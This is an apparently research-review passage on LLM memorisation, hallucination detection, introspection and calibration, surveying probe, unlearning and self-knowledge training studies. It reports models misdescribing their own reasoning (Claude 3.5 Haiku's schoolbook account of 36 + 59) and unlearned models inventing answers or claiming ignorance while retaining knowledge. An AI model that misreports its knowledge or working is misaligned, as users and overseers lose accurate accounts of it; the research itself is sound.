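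Cheang and colleagues then tried to detect each type of error with five methods. Three were probes of different parts of the model's activity, and the other two used the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
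|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to self-knowledge, because the probability of an answer is one measure of the model's confidence. Llama was about as confident in its associated hallucinations as in its correct answers, but much less confident in its unassociated hallucinations. The best probe reached 0.69 on the associated hallucinations, so the model's activity contained some information about truth that its answer probabilities did not.

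Training the models to decline questions gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated ones and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

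### How far the sorting produced the result

Part of this contrast follows from how the errors were sorted. Cheang and colleagues classed hallucinations as associated when they depended on the subject at least as strongly as an average correct answer does, and then found that these errors resembled correct answers. They acknowledge that the similarity in attention is expected.

Their method probably also selects for confidence. Hiding Obama's name can shift a model's probabilities a lot if the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 90%, but may shift them little if it spreads its probability over fifty cities. Errors with a large shift will therefore tend to be confident, which makes them hard to detect from the probability of the answer. Comparing associated and unassociated errors of equal probability would show how much this matters.

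As a further check, Cheang and colleagues corrupted the model's activity at the subject's name and at the last token, which the sorting had not touched. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, but had much less effect on unassociated hallucinations. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because if blocking attention shows that an answer depends on the subject, corrupting the subject's own activity will usually show the same.

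In Llama, the activity at the subject's name was about equally strong for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but roughly 5% weaker in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. Popular subjects accounted for most of the correct answers and associated hallucinations. Both findings fit the explanation that the model has stored a lot about some subjects and draws on it for true and false answers alike.

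All of these comparisons are between recall and guessing. None of the sentences required a derivation, so the experiment cannot show whether a model's activity would differ between "Chicago" and an answer it had worked out. Like the research on features for known names, the experiment found a signal for stored knowledge. It also partly supports Kale and Nadadur, because a strong association raised confidence even where it led to a false answer. But an association between Obama and Chicago comes from many texts, and a model can have it without memorising any of them.

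### Two routes to a truth signal

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, are more optimistic about reading truth from a model's activity. They tested 12 models on four sets of factual questions and trained probes to predict whether each answer was false. They then blocked the flow of information from the most important words in the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?"

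For some answers, the block reversed the probe's prediction. Luo and colleagues call these answers question-anchored, because the signal that the answer is true or false depends on the link between question and answer. For the rest, which they call answer-anchored, the prediction stayed the same. When they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, the probe's predictions changed a great deal for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. The wording of an answer can evidently contain hints about whether it is false.

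Question-anchored answers were more often correct and more often about popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that models use this route when they have stored the relevant fact. But their sorting method could produce part of this pattern. If hiding the question usually shifts a probe's output towards "false", most verdicts that change will have started as "true", and most of those answers will be correct. This could also explain the link with popularity, since models are more often right about popular subjects.

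The two studies are compatible because they measured different effects of blocking attention. Cheang and colleagues measured the effect on the model's answer, while Luo and colleagues measured the effect on a probe's classification of that answer. A probe can also score well on an ordinary set of questions by detecting guesses, which made up most of the errors in Cheang and colleagues' data. When Cheang and colleagues mixed guesses with associated errors, Llama's detection scores fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Luo and colleagues did not report separate scores for associated errors, so their probes might have missed many of them.

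Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which route a model was using from its ordinary activity, with nothing blocked. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models they report. They describe this as "self-awareness", but they never asked the models which route they were using, and a probe can detect a property that plays no part in a model's judgement of itself.

Their comparison of detection methods illustrates the difference. One method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Others use the scores from which the model calculates its token probabilities. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four sets of questions.

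| Method of detecting false answers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.50–0.56 | 0.45–0.58 |
| Average score of the answer's tokens | 0.52–0.75 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Lowest score among the answer's tokens | 0.57–0.85 | 0.54–0.87 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.70–0.89 | 0.74–0.87 |
| Probe adjusted for the two routes | 0.79–0.94 | 0.79–0.93 |

The probes extracted far more information about whether an answer was true than the models' own verdicts contained. Both models are base models of seven or eight billion parameters, with no training in answering questions about themselves, so the gap may be smaller in a modern chatbot. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on many answers that researchers had already marked as true or false.

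### Remembering who supplied a word

If a model could report whether it had recalled or derived an answer, that would be similar to the source monitoring that Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay described in people. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models with 12 billion parameters or more. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to supply a second to pair with it. For each pair, the model then had to say whether the second word had come from the user or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

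When asked immediately, all six models identified every word they had supplied as their own. Each word was still in the context, a line or two earlier, so the task required little more than retrieving it.

The task became much harder when the models went through a whole list before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Random answers would score 50% on each, so most of this difference reflects a tendency to say that a word came from the user. Most models, with the clear exception of Llama 3.3 70B, could barely tell the two sources apart on a measure that corrects for this tendency.

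Across all the delayed tests, the models were almost equally confident in their correct and incorrect attributions, with averages that differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Telling the models after each answer whether they had been right did not fix this. With feedback and the shorter list, Llama 3.3 became better at identifying sources, but it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Ranjan and colleagues trace this mainly to a difference in its confidence between the two sources.

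These results concern whether a model can tell where words in a conversation came from, which it can check in the text itself. An answer recalled from training has no such record. A model could pass the conversation test without having any internal signal of recall, or have one and still fail because it handles long lists badly. The delayed test may also have been harder because Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum text length at its default, so the earliest words may have been cut from some of the longer conversations.

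### Tests of introspection

If a model can inspect its own workings, its statements should tell us something about it that an outsider could not have guessed. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built a test on this idea. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

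direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. For the stated preference, they asked the model which sentence was better and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies.

If a model can inspect its own probabilities, the preferences it states should match those probabilities better than they match any other model's. Similar models will have similar preferences anyway, so Song and colleagues included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of another such version. Song and colleagues also found no evidence of self-inspection in a second experiment, on predicting words.

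The models judged grammar well by both methods, so they had understood the questions. But the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, and agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. Moran and Whiting found a similar lack of individual self-knowledge in models' confidence.

Researchers have more recently reported experimental signs of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a claim of introspection must meet two conditions. The model's report must depend on internal states that cannot be predicted from the prompt alone. The model must also represent something about those states, such as "I guessed this answer", and not merely react to them. Song and colleagues' test addresses only the first condition.

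In one of the re-examined experiments, Steinmetz Yalon and others gave models prompts that contradicted a stored fact, for instance by naming Rome as the capital of France. They calculated from the model's activity how strongly it favoured the stored answer and the contradicting one, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B predicted the right group 46% of the time for the stored answer and 54% for the contradicting one, where chance is about 33%.

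Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the model's representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before it processed the prompt. The classifiers scored 50% and 55%. Reports that seem to describe a conflict inside the model may therefore reflect something as simple as how common the names are. The comparison does not prove that the model used the same clues, since the classifiers learned from hundreds of examples and the model from only 30, but it does mean we need not assume that the model introspected.

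They also revisited an experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered the activity of Claude models to represent a chosen concept, then asked the models whether they detected an injected "thought". The models sometimes reported one, and seldom did so when nothing had been injected. The prompt gives no clue about the injection, so the experiment meets the condition about privileged information. But a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual, without recognising that someone had changed its activity.

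To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activity unaltered but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's main result, but they also often reported an injected thought in these added trials. When given a third option, for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

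Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used, and they do not conclude that language models are incapable of introspection. Their results suggest that a model might report having "memorised" an answer because the question looks like a famous puzzle, which an outsider could also see. Reports made this way would be useful, but they would be wrong when the model had solved a famous puzzle afresh or memorised an obscure one.

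### How a model explains 36 + 59

The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to unfamiliar names also traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model used two sets of features in parallel, which together produced 95. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other dealt only with the final digits, and worked like a stored table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

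When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

The model combined recall and derivation, looking up the final digit in a stored table and using an estimate to work out the rest. Its explanation mentioned neither the table nor the estimate. The explanation apparently came from stored text, while other stored material helped produce the answer. A probe might have detected the use of the table, but the user would have read only about carrying the 1.

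This is one example from an older model, and it does not show that the model misjudged whether 95 was right. People who know that seven eights are fifty-six can rarely say how they retrieved it, yet they can be justifiably certain of it. Similarly, a model can predict which questions it can answer without being able to report how it answers them. But it cannot safely treat its explanation as evidence that an answer is right, because a model that describes the schoolbook method after every addition would give the same description after recalling a wrong total.

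### From a readable signal to one the model uses

A model's confidence can depend on whether it recalled an answer only if the model has a signal of recall and that signal affects the confidence it reports. A probe can establish only that the signal exists. Hong and colleagues pushed the signal up and down and showed that it can influence answers, but they did not measure its effect on stated confidence.

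A direct test could start with a model that can derive the answers to a set of logic puzzles. Researchers would train it further on a random half of the puzzles, with their answers, until it had memorised them. Because the split was random, a puzzle's wording or difficulty would not reveal which half it belonged to. A probe that could tell the two halves apart would therefore have to be detecting an effect of the training. Testing the model on altered versions of the puzzles would help to check whether it was recalling the answers to the ones it had seen rather than deriving them.

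The researchers could then strengthen or weaken the signal the probe had found and ask the model for its confidence each time. They would compare only cases in which its answer stayed the same, since a different answer could change its confidence for other reasons. If strengthening the recall signal raised confidence even in wrong answers to altered puzzles, that would be good evidence for Kale and Nadadur's view. If confidence did not change, the model would have a recall signal but not use it when estimating its confidence.

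The distinction also affects how developers could reduce overconfidence. Post-training might teach a model to act on a signal it already has, much as Cheang and colleagues taught Llama to refuse most of the questions it had been guessing at. Their attempt to do the same for false answers based on real associations mostly failed, probably because the model's activity was so similar for those answers and true ones.

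## Whether changing one failure changes the other

If memorisation causes poor self-knowledge, then the more a model memorises, the less accurate its confidence should be. Comparing existing models cannot settle this, because newer models, such as the reasoning models that did better on mARC, differ from older ones in many ways. Experiments that change one of the two failures in a model and then measure the other are more informative.

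The three views lead to different predictions. Kale and Nadadur's argument implies that overconfidence should rise and fall with memorisation. If training and scoring are the cause, developers should be able to improve self-knowledge without changing what a model has stored. If self-knowledge depends on memory, it should improve when memories are complete and worsen when they are damaged.

### Repeating the same training problems

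Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (August 2025), Ruan and colleagues studied the effect of repeating those examples many times. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and compared the model after three passes through the data with the model after ten.

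| Measure | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on the same problems with a neutral sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar test sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| AUROC for telling training problems from unseen ones | 0.585 | 0.722 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |

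The fourth row confirms that the model had memorised more, because an outsider could more easily tell which problems it had trained on. Its calibration was also worse, and most of its answers now had a confidence above 0.9. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same at both points, so a decline in school mathematics alone does not explain the overconfidence.

The cause lies in how fine-tuning treats alternatives. At each step of a solution, training adjusts the score of every possible next token according to

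gradient = p(j) − 1 for the token in the training solution, and p(j) for every other token j

where p(j) is the model's current probability for that token. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the printed token always gains and all the others lose, including those that would have begun an equally valid solution. After enough repetition, the model gives very little probability to any route except the one it favours. It can still reach the right answer by that route, which is why accuracy holds up.

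Ruan and colleagues found that accuracy also stayed stable while the probability of other valid solutions fell in Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models, and on programming and science questions. Their calibration result, however, comes only from this one pair of Llama models. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the model's own solution. Repetition directly raises those probabilities, so part of the link between memorisation and overconfidence is built into the measure. The model's stated confidence might not have changed.

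A further problem is that the second model had also trained for more than three times as long. Training another copy for just as long on fresh problems would show whether repetition matters or only the amount of training. Ruan and colleagues do offer a promising tool for such a test. They gave less weight to tokens that the model already predicted confidently:

weight of a token = 1 − the model's probability for it

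After ten passes, this version was as accurate as the ordinary one on GSM8K and more accurate on the less similar test sets. Its perplexity on the reference solutions, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability, was less than half that of the ordinary version. If it were also better calibrated, that would be good evidence that reducing memorisation can reduce overconfidence without reducing ability.

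### Confidence about people the model has never read about

Learning facts can also change a model's confidence about facts it has not learned. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked this from the start of training. They invented 64,000 people, gave each a birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes, and trained a small model on their biographies. The facts were arbitrary, so the model could not derive one from another. Each test biography used sentence patterns the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a sentence from training.

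The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute was, for instance which employers had the most staff. It then made almost no progress for a long period, while it developed the internal connections needed to look up a fact from a name. It learned facts about particular people only after that.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who appeared nowhere in its training data. The best it could do for them was to give each employer a probability equal to its overall share. Suppose there are ten equally common employers. A model that gives each 10% has an average penalty of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If it instead gives 91% to one employer and 1% to each of the others, it will be right about a stranger one time in ten, and its average penalty will be

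−0.1 × ln 0.91 − 0.9 × ln 0.01 = 4.15

A penalty above 2.30 therefore means that the model is overconfident about strangers. In the experiment, the penalty stayed at the equivalent of 2.30 while the model knew nothing about individuals. It rose above that level shortly after the model began to learn facts about some people, because this learning made the model overconfident about others.

This result fits Kale and Nadadur's argument better than most evidence from finished models does, because overconfidence spread from stored cases to new ones within a single training run. But the model had learned facts it could recall in new wording, which differs from memorising particular passages. It also kept some self-knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues found that its probabilities were less concentrated on one answer for unfamiliar people than for people in its training data, so a high confidence threshold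 could have filtered out some of the false answers.

The training data may also have contributed. Every biography followed a name with that person's attributes, so the training data had no examples where the right response to a name was uncertainty. Adding biographies that say some facts are unknown would test this. If the model then stayed calibrated about people absent from its training data while learning just as many facts, the cause would be what training rewards, not the storage of facts.

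### False statements that training rewards

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) uses an example to illustrate how reinforcement learning makes a model store its own mistakes. A model is asked for the world's highest mountain. In its chain of thought, it places Mount Everest in Arizona, then corrects itself and gives the right final answer. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it strengthens the whole chain of thought, including the false claim about Arizona.

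They trained six open models and turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, in which the false statement was one of four options. The memorisation score is

score = average rate of choosing the false statement in later versions of the model − rate just before training on it

The average score was 4.83 percentage points for false statements from rewarded answers and 0.17 for false statements the models made about questions outside the training set. Models memorised statements they had retracted in the chain of thought about as strongly as statements they had not retracted.

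Rewarding a false statement also made the model less likely to abstain when later asked about it, by 7.23% on average. What the model stored and its self-knowledge therefore changed together for the same items, but the reward could have caused both changes. Training that rewards right answers tends to discourage abstention on all questions, so abstention would have to fall further on these items than on others to show an effect of the stored statement.

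Atmakuru and Goyal found the strongest memorisation on the hardest training questions, where the models gave few right answers. A model's ability to detect its own possible errors matters most on those questions.

### Partial and outdated memory

All three experiments added something to a model's memory, but damaging the memory can have a similar effect. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper listed on the ICML website, compares models weakened in several ways, such as making them smaller, cutting their reasoning short, storing their weights less precisely or degrading part of their memory. It also tests models that answer from evidence in the prompt. Models with similar accuracy often had very different calibration. Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence in the prompt.

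The paper's abstract gives no figures and does not name the models, so it is unclear how large the effect is or how memory was degraded. The direction of the effect agrees with the case of Andrej Karpathy, whose name Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised even though it could not recall the titles of his papers.

Zucchet and colleagues' experiment contains a second, independent sign of the same effect. After their model had learned facts about 64,000 people, they fine-tuned it on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people, while learning very little about the new ones. Its average penalty on the original people rose to about that of a model with no information about individuals, yet it still got some of their facts right. A calibrated model with some remaining knowledge would have had a lower penalty, so this one was probably giving high probabilities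 to wrong answers about people it had partly forgotten.

If partial memory is the worst state for self-knowledge, storing more can either raise or lower overconfidence. Suppose a model's training data contains nothing about a certain chemist, and the model declines to say where she was born. After training on fifty lists of prizewinners that include her name, it recognises the name and guesses a birthplace. After training on her biography, it gives the correct one. Overconfidence rises at the second stage and falls at the third. An experiment that compared only the first two stages would support Kale and Nadadur, while one that compared only the last two would support the view that memory helps self-knowledge.

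Researchers would therefore have to measure confidence at several levels of exposure. For altered problems, the equivalent of a complete memory might be having stored the familiar puzzle along with either the reason its solution works or the altered version.

### Removing memorised text from a model

The opposite experiment is to reduce memorisation. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this without listing the passages to remove. The method uses curvature, a measure of how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change in a given direction.

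A direction that many kinds of text rely on has high curvature on average, because changing it harms the model's predictions almost everywhere. A direction that serves only one memorised passage matters a great deal for that passage and hardly at all for others, so its curvature is low when averaged over a large sample of text. The method has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model, and record the activity entering each chosen block of weights and the error signals coming back to it.
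2. Use these records to split the block into components.
3. Estimate the curvature of each component as λ × μ, where λ measures its share of the error signals and μ its share of the incoming activity.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and remove the rest.

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied this to three layers of OLMo 2 7B. The model exactly completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. The next table compares the edited model with the original on several kinds of task.

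| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model reasoned logically almost as well as the original, which supports the idea that recall and derivation depend on partly different weights. Its mathematics suffered more. In one school problem about sheep, it wrote the same working as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to make 220 instead of 260. The original may have relied on memorised sums, though Merullo and colleagues note that precise calculation may instead need specialised weights that few other tasks use.

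These results measure accuracy and not confidence, so they don't answer the question about self-knowledge, but the edited model would be very useful for answering it. Kale and Nadadur's argument implies that the edit should improve calibration, since the model has fewer stored solutions to mistake for skill. If partial memory causes overconfidence, the edit could make calibration worse. The edit hardly affected facts that are common in training text, but accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives, one of the rarest types of fact, fell by 78%. A model that still recognises a company but has lost the name of its chief executive is in the position Claude was in with Karpathy's papers.

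In the sheep problem, the edited model's working showed no sign that its arithmetic had become unreliable. If the model remained as confident in such answers as it was before the edit, removing memorised material would have increased its overconfidence.

### Forgetting a subject without abstaining

Removing low-curvature weights reduces recitation in general, but such edits cannot delete specific information, as *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) notes. Unlearning methods are meant to do that, such as by removing dangerous knowledge or private data. A model that has successfully unlearned a subject should answer questions about it by saying that it doesn't know.

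Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods and found that none reliably produced this behaviour. One example concerned Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew because it increased the risk of heart disease. A model that had unlearned Vioxx through RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the chosen subject, invented a false description of the drug. Another method left its model repeating meaningless tokens. Models trained with either of these families of methods seldom declined to answer questions on the forgotten subject, even when the prompt strongly reminded them that they could.

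A third family of methods trains the model to reply "I don't know". These models declined to answer more often, but multiple-choice tests showed that they still had much of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. The "I don't know" replies misreported what the models had stored, so they were no better as self-knowledge than the false answers.

Gu and colleagues took care to separate real abstention from its appearance. They asked each question a second time and calculated

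stable refusal rate = share of questions declined at first × share of those declined again

Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an extra option in multiple-choice tests, then replaced it with "I like the weather in California". Some models often chose the extra option in both versions, so they were responding to its position rather than its meaning. When the researchers shuffled the options, those models chose it only about as often as chance.

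These experiments count against the simplest form of the argument that the two failures have one cause. Removing stored material did not improve the models' judgement of what they knew, and afterwards they often gave false answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. The experiments are a weaker test of Kale and Nadadur's own claim, because that claim concerns solutions to particular problems. Unlearning a whole subject also leaves a model familiar with the subject's names and vocabulary, so it may produce the partial memory that makes overconfidence worse.

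Gu and colleagues then added a second stage of training for models that had unlearned a subject with RMU. It shifted the models' internal activity on that subject towards the pattern that normally goes with refusing. The new method, ReVa, had the highest stable refusal rate, nearly twice that of the next best. Forgetting and abstaining thus needed separate training. This agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that post-training teaches a model to act on a signal of unfamiliarity it already has.

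### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Researchers can also change self-knowledge. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, did this with ten small open models, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the right option, then trained an adapted copy of the model to predict that probability from the question alone. They tested the copies on questions from topics that were not in the training set.

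Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). The trained copies' predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Part of this improvement may come from the change in format, because the copies gave their predictions through a probe instead of in words.

Training did not change the original models, which gave all the answers, so they kept everything they had memorised. Predictions of their accuracy still became much better, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that stored answers inevitably spoil self-knowledge. The result fits the view that models have usable information about their own errors but ordinary training does not teach them to report it. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) starts from the same premise, that models maintain internal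 signals of uncertainty which their stated confidence reflects poorly.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the copies had learned. One possibility was accuracy itself. Another was consistency, or how strongly the model favours one option, whether or not it is right:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero if one option has all the probability and log M if the options are equally likely. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

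Whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. On arithmetic, where the training and test topics were very similar, one Qwen model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical questions from new specialities, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the trained copy often predicted success on questions that the model reliably got wrong. Copies trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when tested on science or medicine.

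This self-knowledge therefore has a memorised part and a general part. On questions like those it was trained on, a copy can predict even the model's confident errors, because it has learned how well the model does on such questions. Yax and colleagues compare this to contamination. On new subjects, the copy can still estimate how settled an answer is. This estimate reflects the model's own state and not only surface cues, but it doesn't help the copy detect a wrong answer that the model always gives. For example, if the model always answers an altered riddle with the original solution, the copy would still give that answer high confidence.

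### Whether trained self-knowledge transfers

In a second experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about themselves in words. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy on both answers for each trivia question, and moves the model's weights towards those of the best copies.

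| Answer to the trivia question | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

If a model were rewarded only for correctly saying whether it knew the answer, it could get the full reward by answering every question wrongly and saying that it didn't know. This scheme gives one point per question for that and two for answering correctly and saying that it knows.

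To measure self-knowledge separately from a general tendency to say yes, Park and colleagues used

d′ = z(share of right answers it said it knew) − z(share of wrong answers it said it knew)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A value of 0 means that the model's replies carry no information about its accuracy, and 1 is moderate.

| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
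|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The published rates imply that, before training, the 3B Qwen model replied that it knew the answer on 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. Its d′ after training was 1.02, slightly above those of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which answer far more trivia questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash had a d′ of 0.68. Its replies about whether it knew the answer were correct on 90.7% of questions, but replying yes every time would have been correct on 92.7%.

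Park and colleagues also tried to rule out surface cues. They taught a model some invented facts, then trained it to judge what it knew, using only ordinary trivia. It also got better at judging whether it knew the invented facts. This improvement can't come from the facts being widely known, because no one outside the experiment had written about them. Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English.

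This result is compatible with those of Yax and colleagues, though it looks more optimistic. A model that outputs "yes" when its answer is consistent and "no" when its answer varies will have a respectable d′ on almost any set of questions, because consistent answers are more often right. Park and colleagues did not separately examine consistent errors, which such a model would miss.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports a similar result. It trained Llama 3.1 8B in a game like Ackerman's Delegate Game, using only the model's choice to answer or pass. After training, the confidence that the model stated in a different task also matched its uncertainty between the answer options more closely, but again did not match the truth any better. Changing the model's activity along certain directions altered its stated confidence but left most of its accuracy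 intact. The same intervention could test a signal of recall, if researchers found one.

The distinction also appears in findings on reinforcement learning. In their survey, Liu, Gani and colleagues report that adding a reward for accurate self-assessment consistently improves "faithful" calibration, meaning a model's words reflect its own uncertainty. But a model can faithfully express great certainty about a false memory, and Cheang and colleagues' refusal training mostly failed to prevent this kind of error.

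### Making the source of an answer explicit

Training for self-knowledge makes a model's confidence better calibrated but does not show the user where an answer came from. Another approach is to have the model tag each step of its working as memory or reasoning, or cite the document where it learned a fact. Tags could improve calibration too, if the model or a program reading its output lowered the confidence whenever the answer to an altered problem relied on a remembered step.

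The tags would first have to be accurate. If another language model supplied them by reading the text of each step, it would probably tag a recited derivation as reasoning, because the two look the same on the page. A model trained on those tags would learn how derivations usually look. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was convincing because it also looked like a usual derivation. Tags based on what the model was trained on would avoid this mistake. For example, researchers could deliberately include some puzzles in the training data and leave others out.

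Even an accurate tag would not expose a false memory, such as the one about Edison and the light bulb. A citation would help more there, because a reader could look up the page and judge its quality. It would help less with an altered riddle, because the source may be reliable about the original riddle and the mistake is applying it to the altered one.

Researchers could test whether tags or citations improve calibration by training two copies of a model on the same material, one with source labels and one without, and comparing their confidence on memorised problems, altered versions and equally hard new ones. A third copy with randomly assigned labels would show whether any benefit came from the source information or from the extra training.
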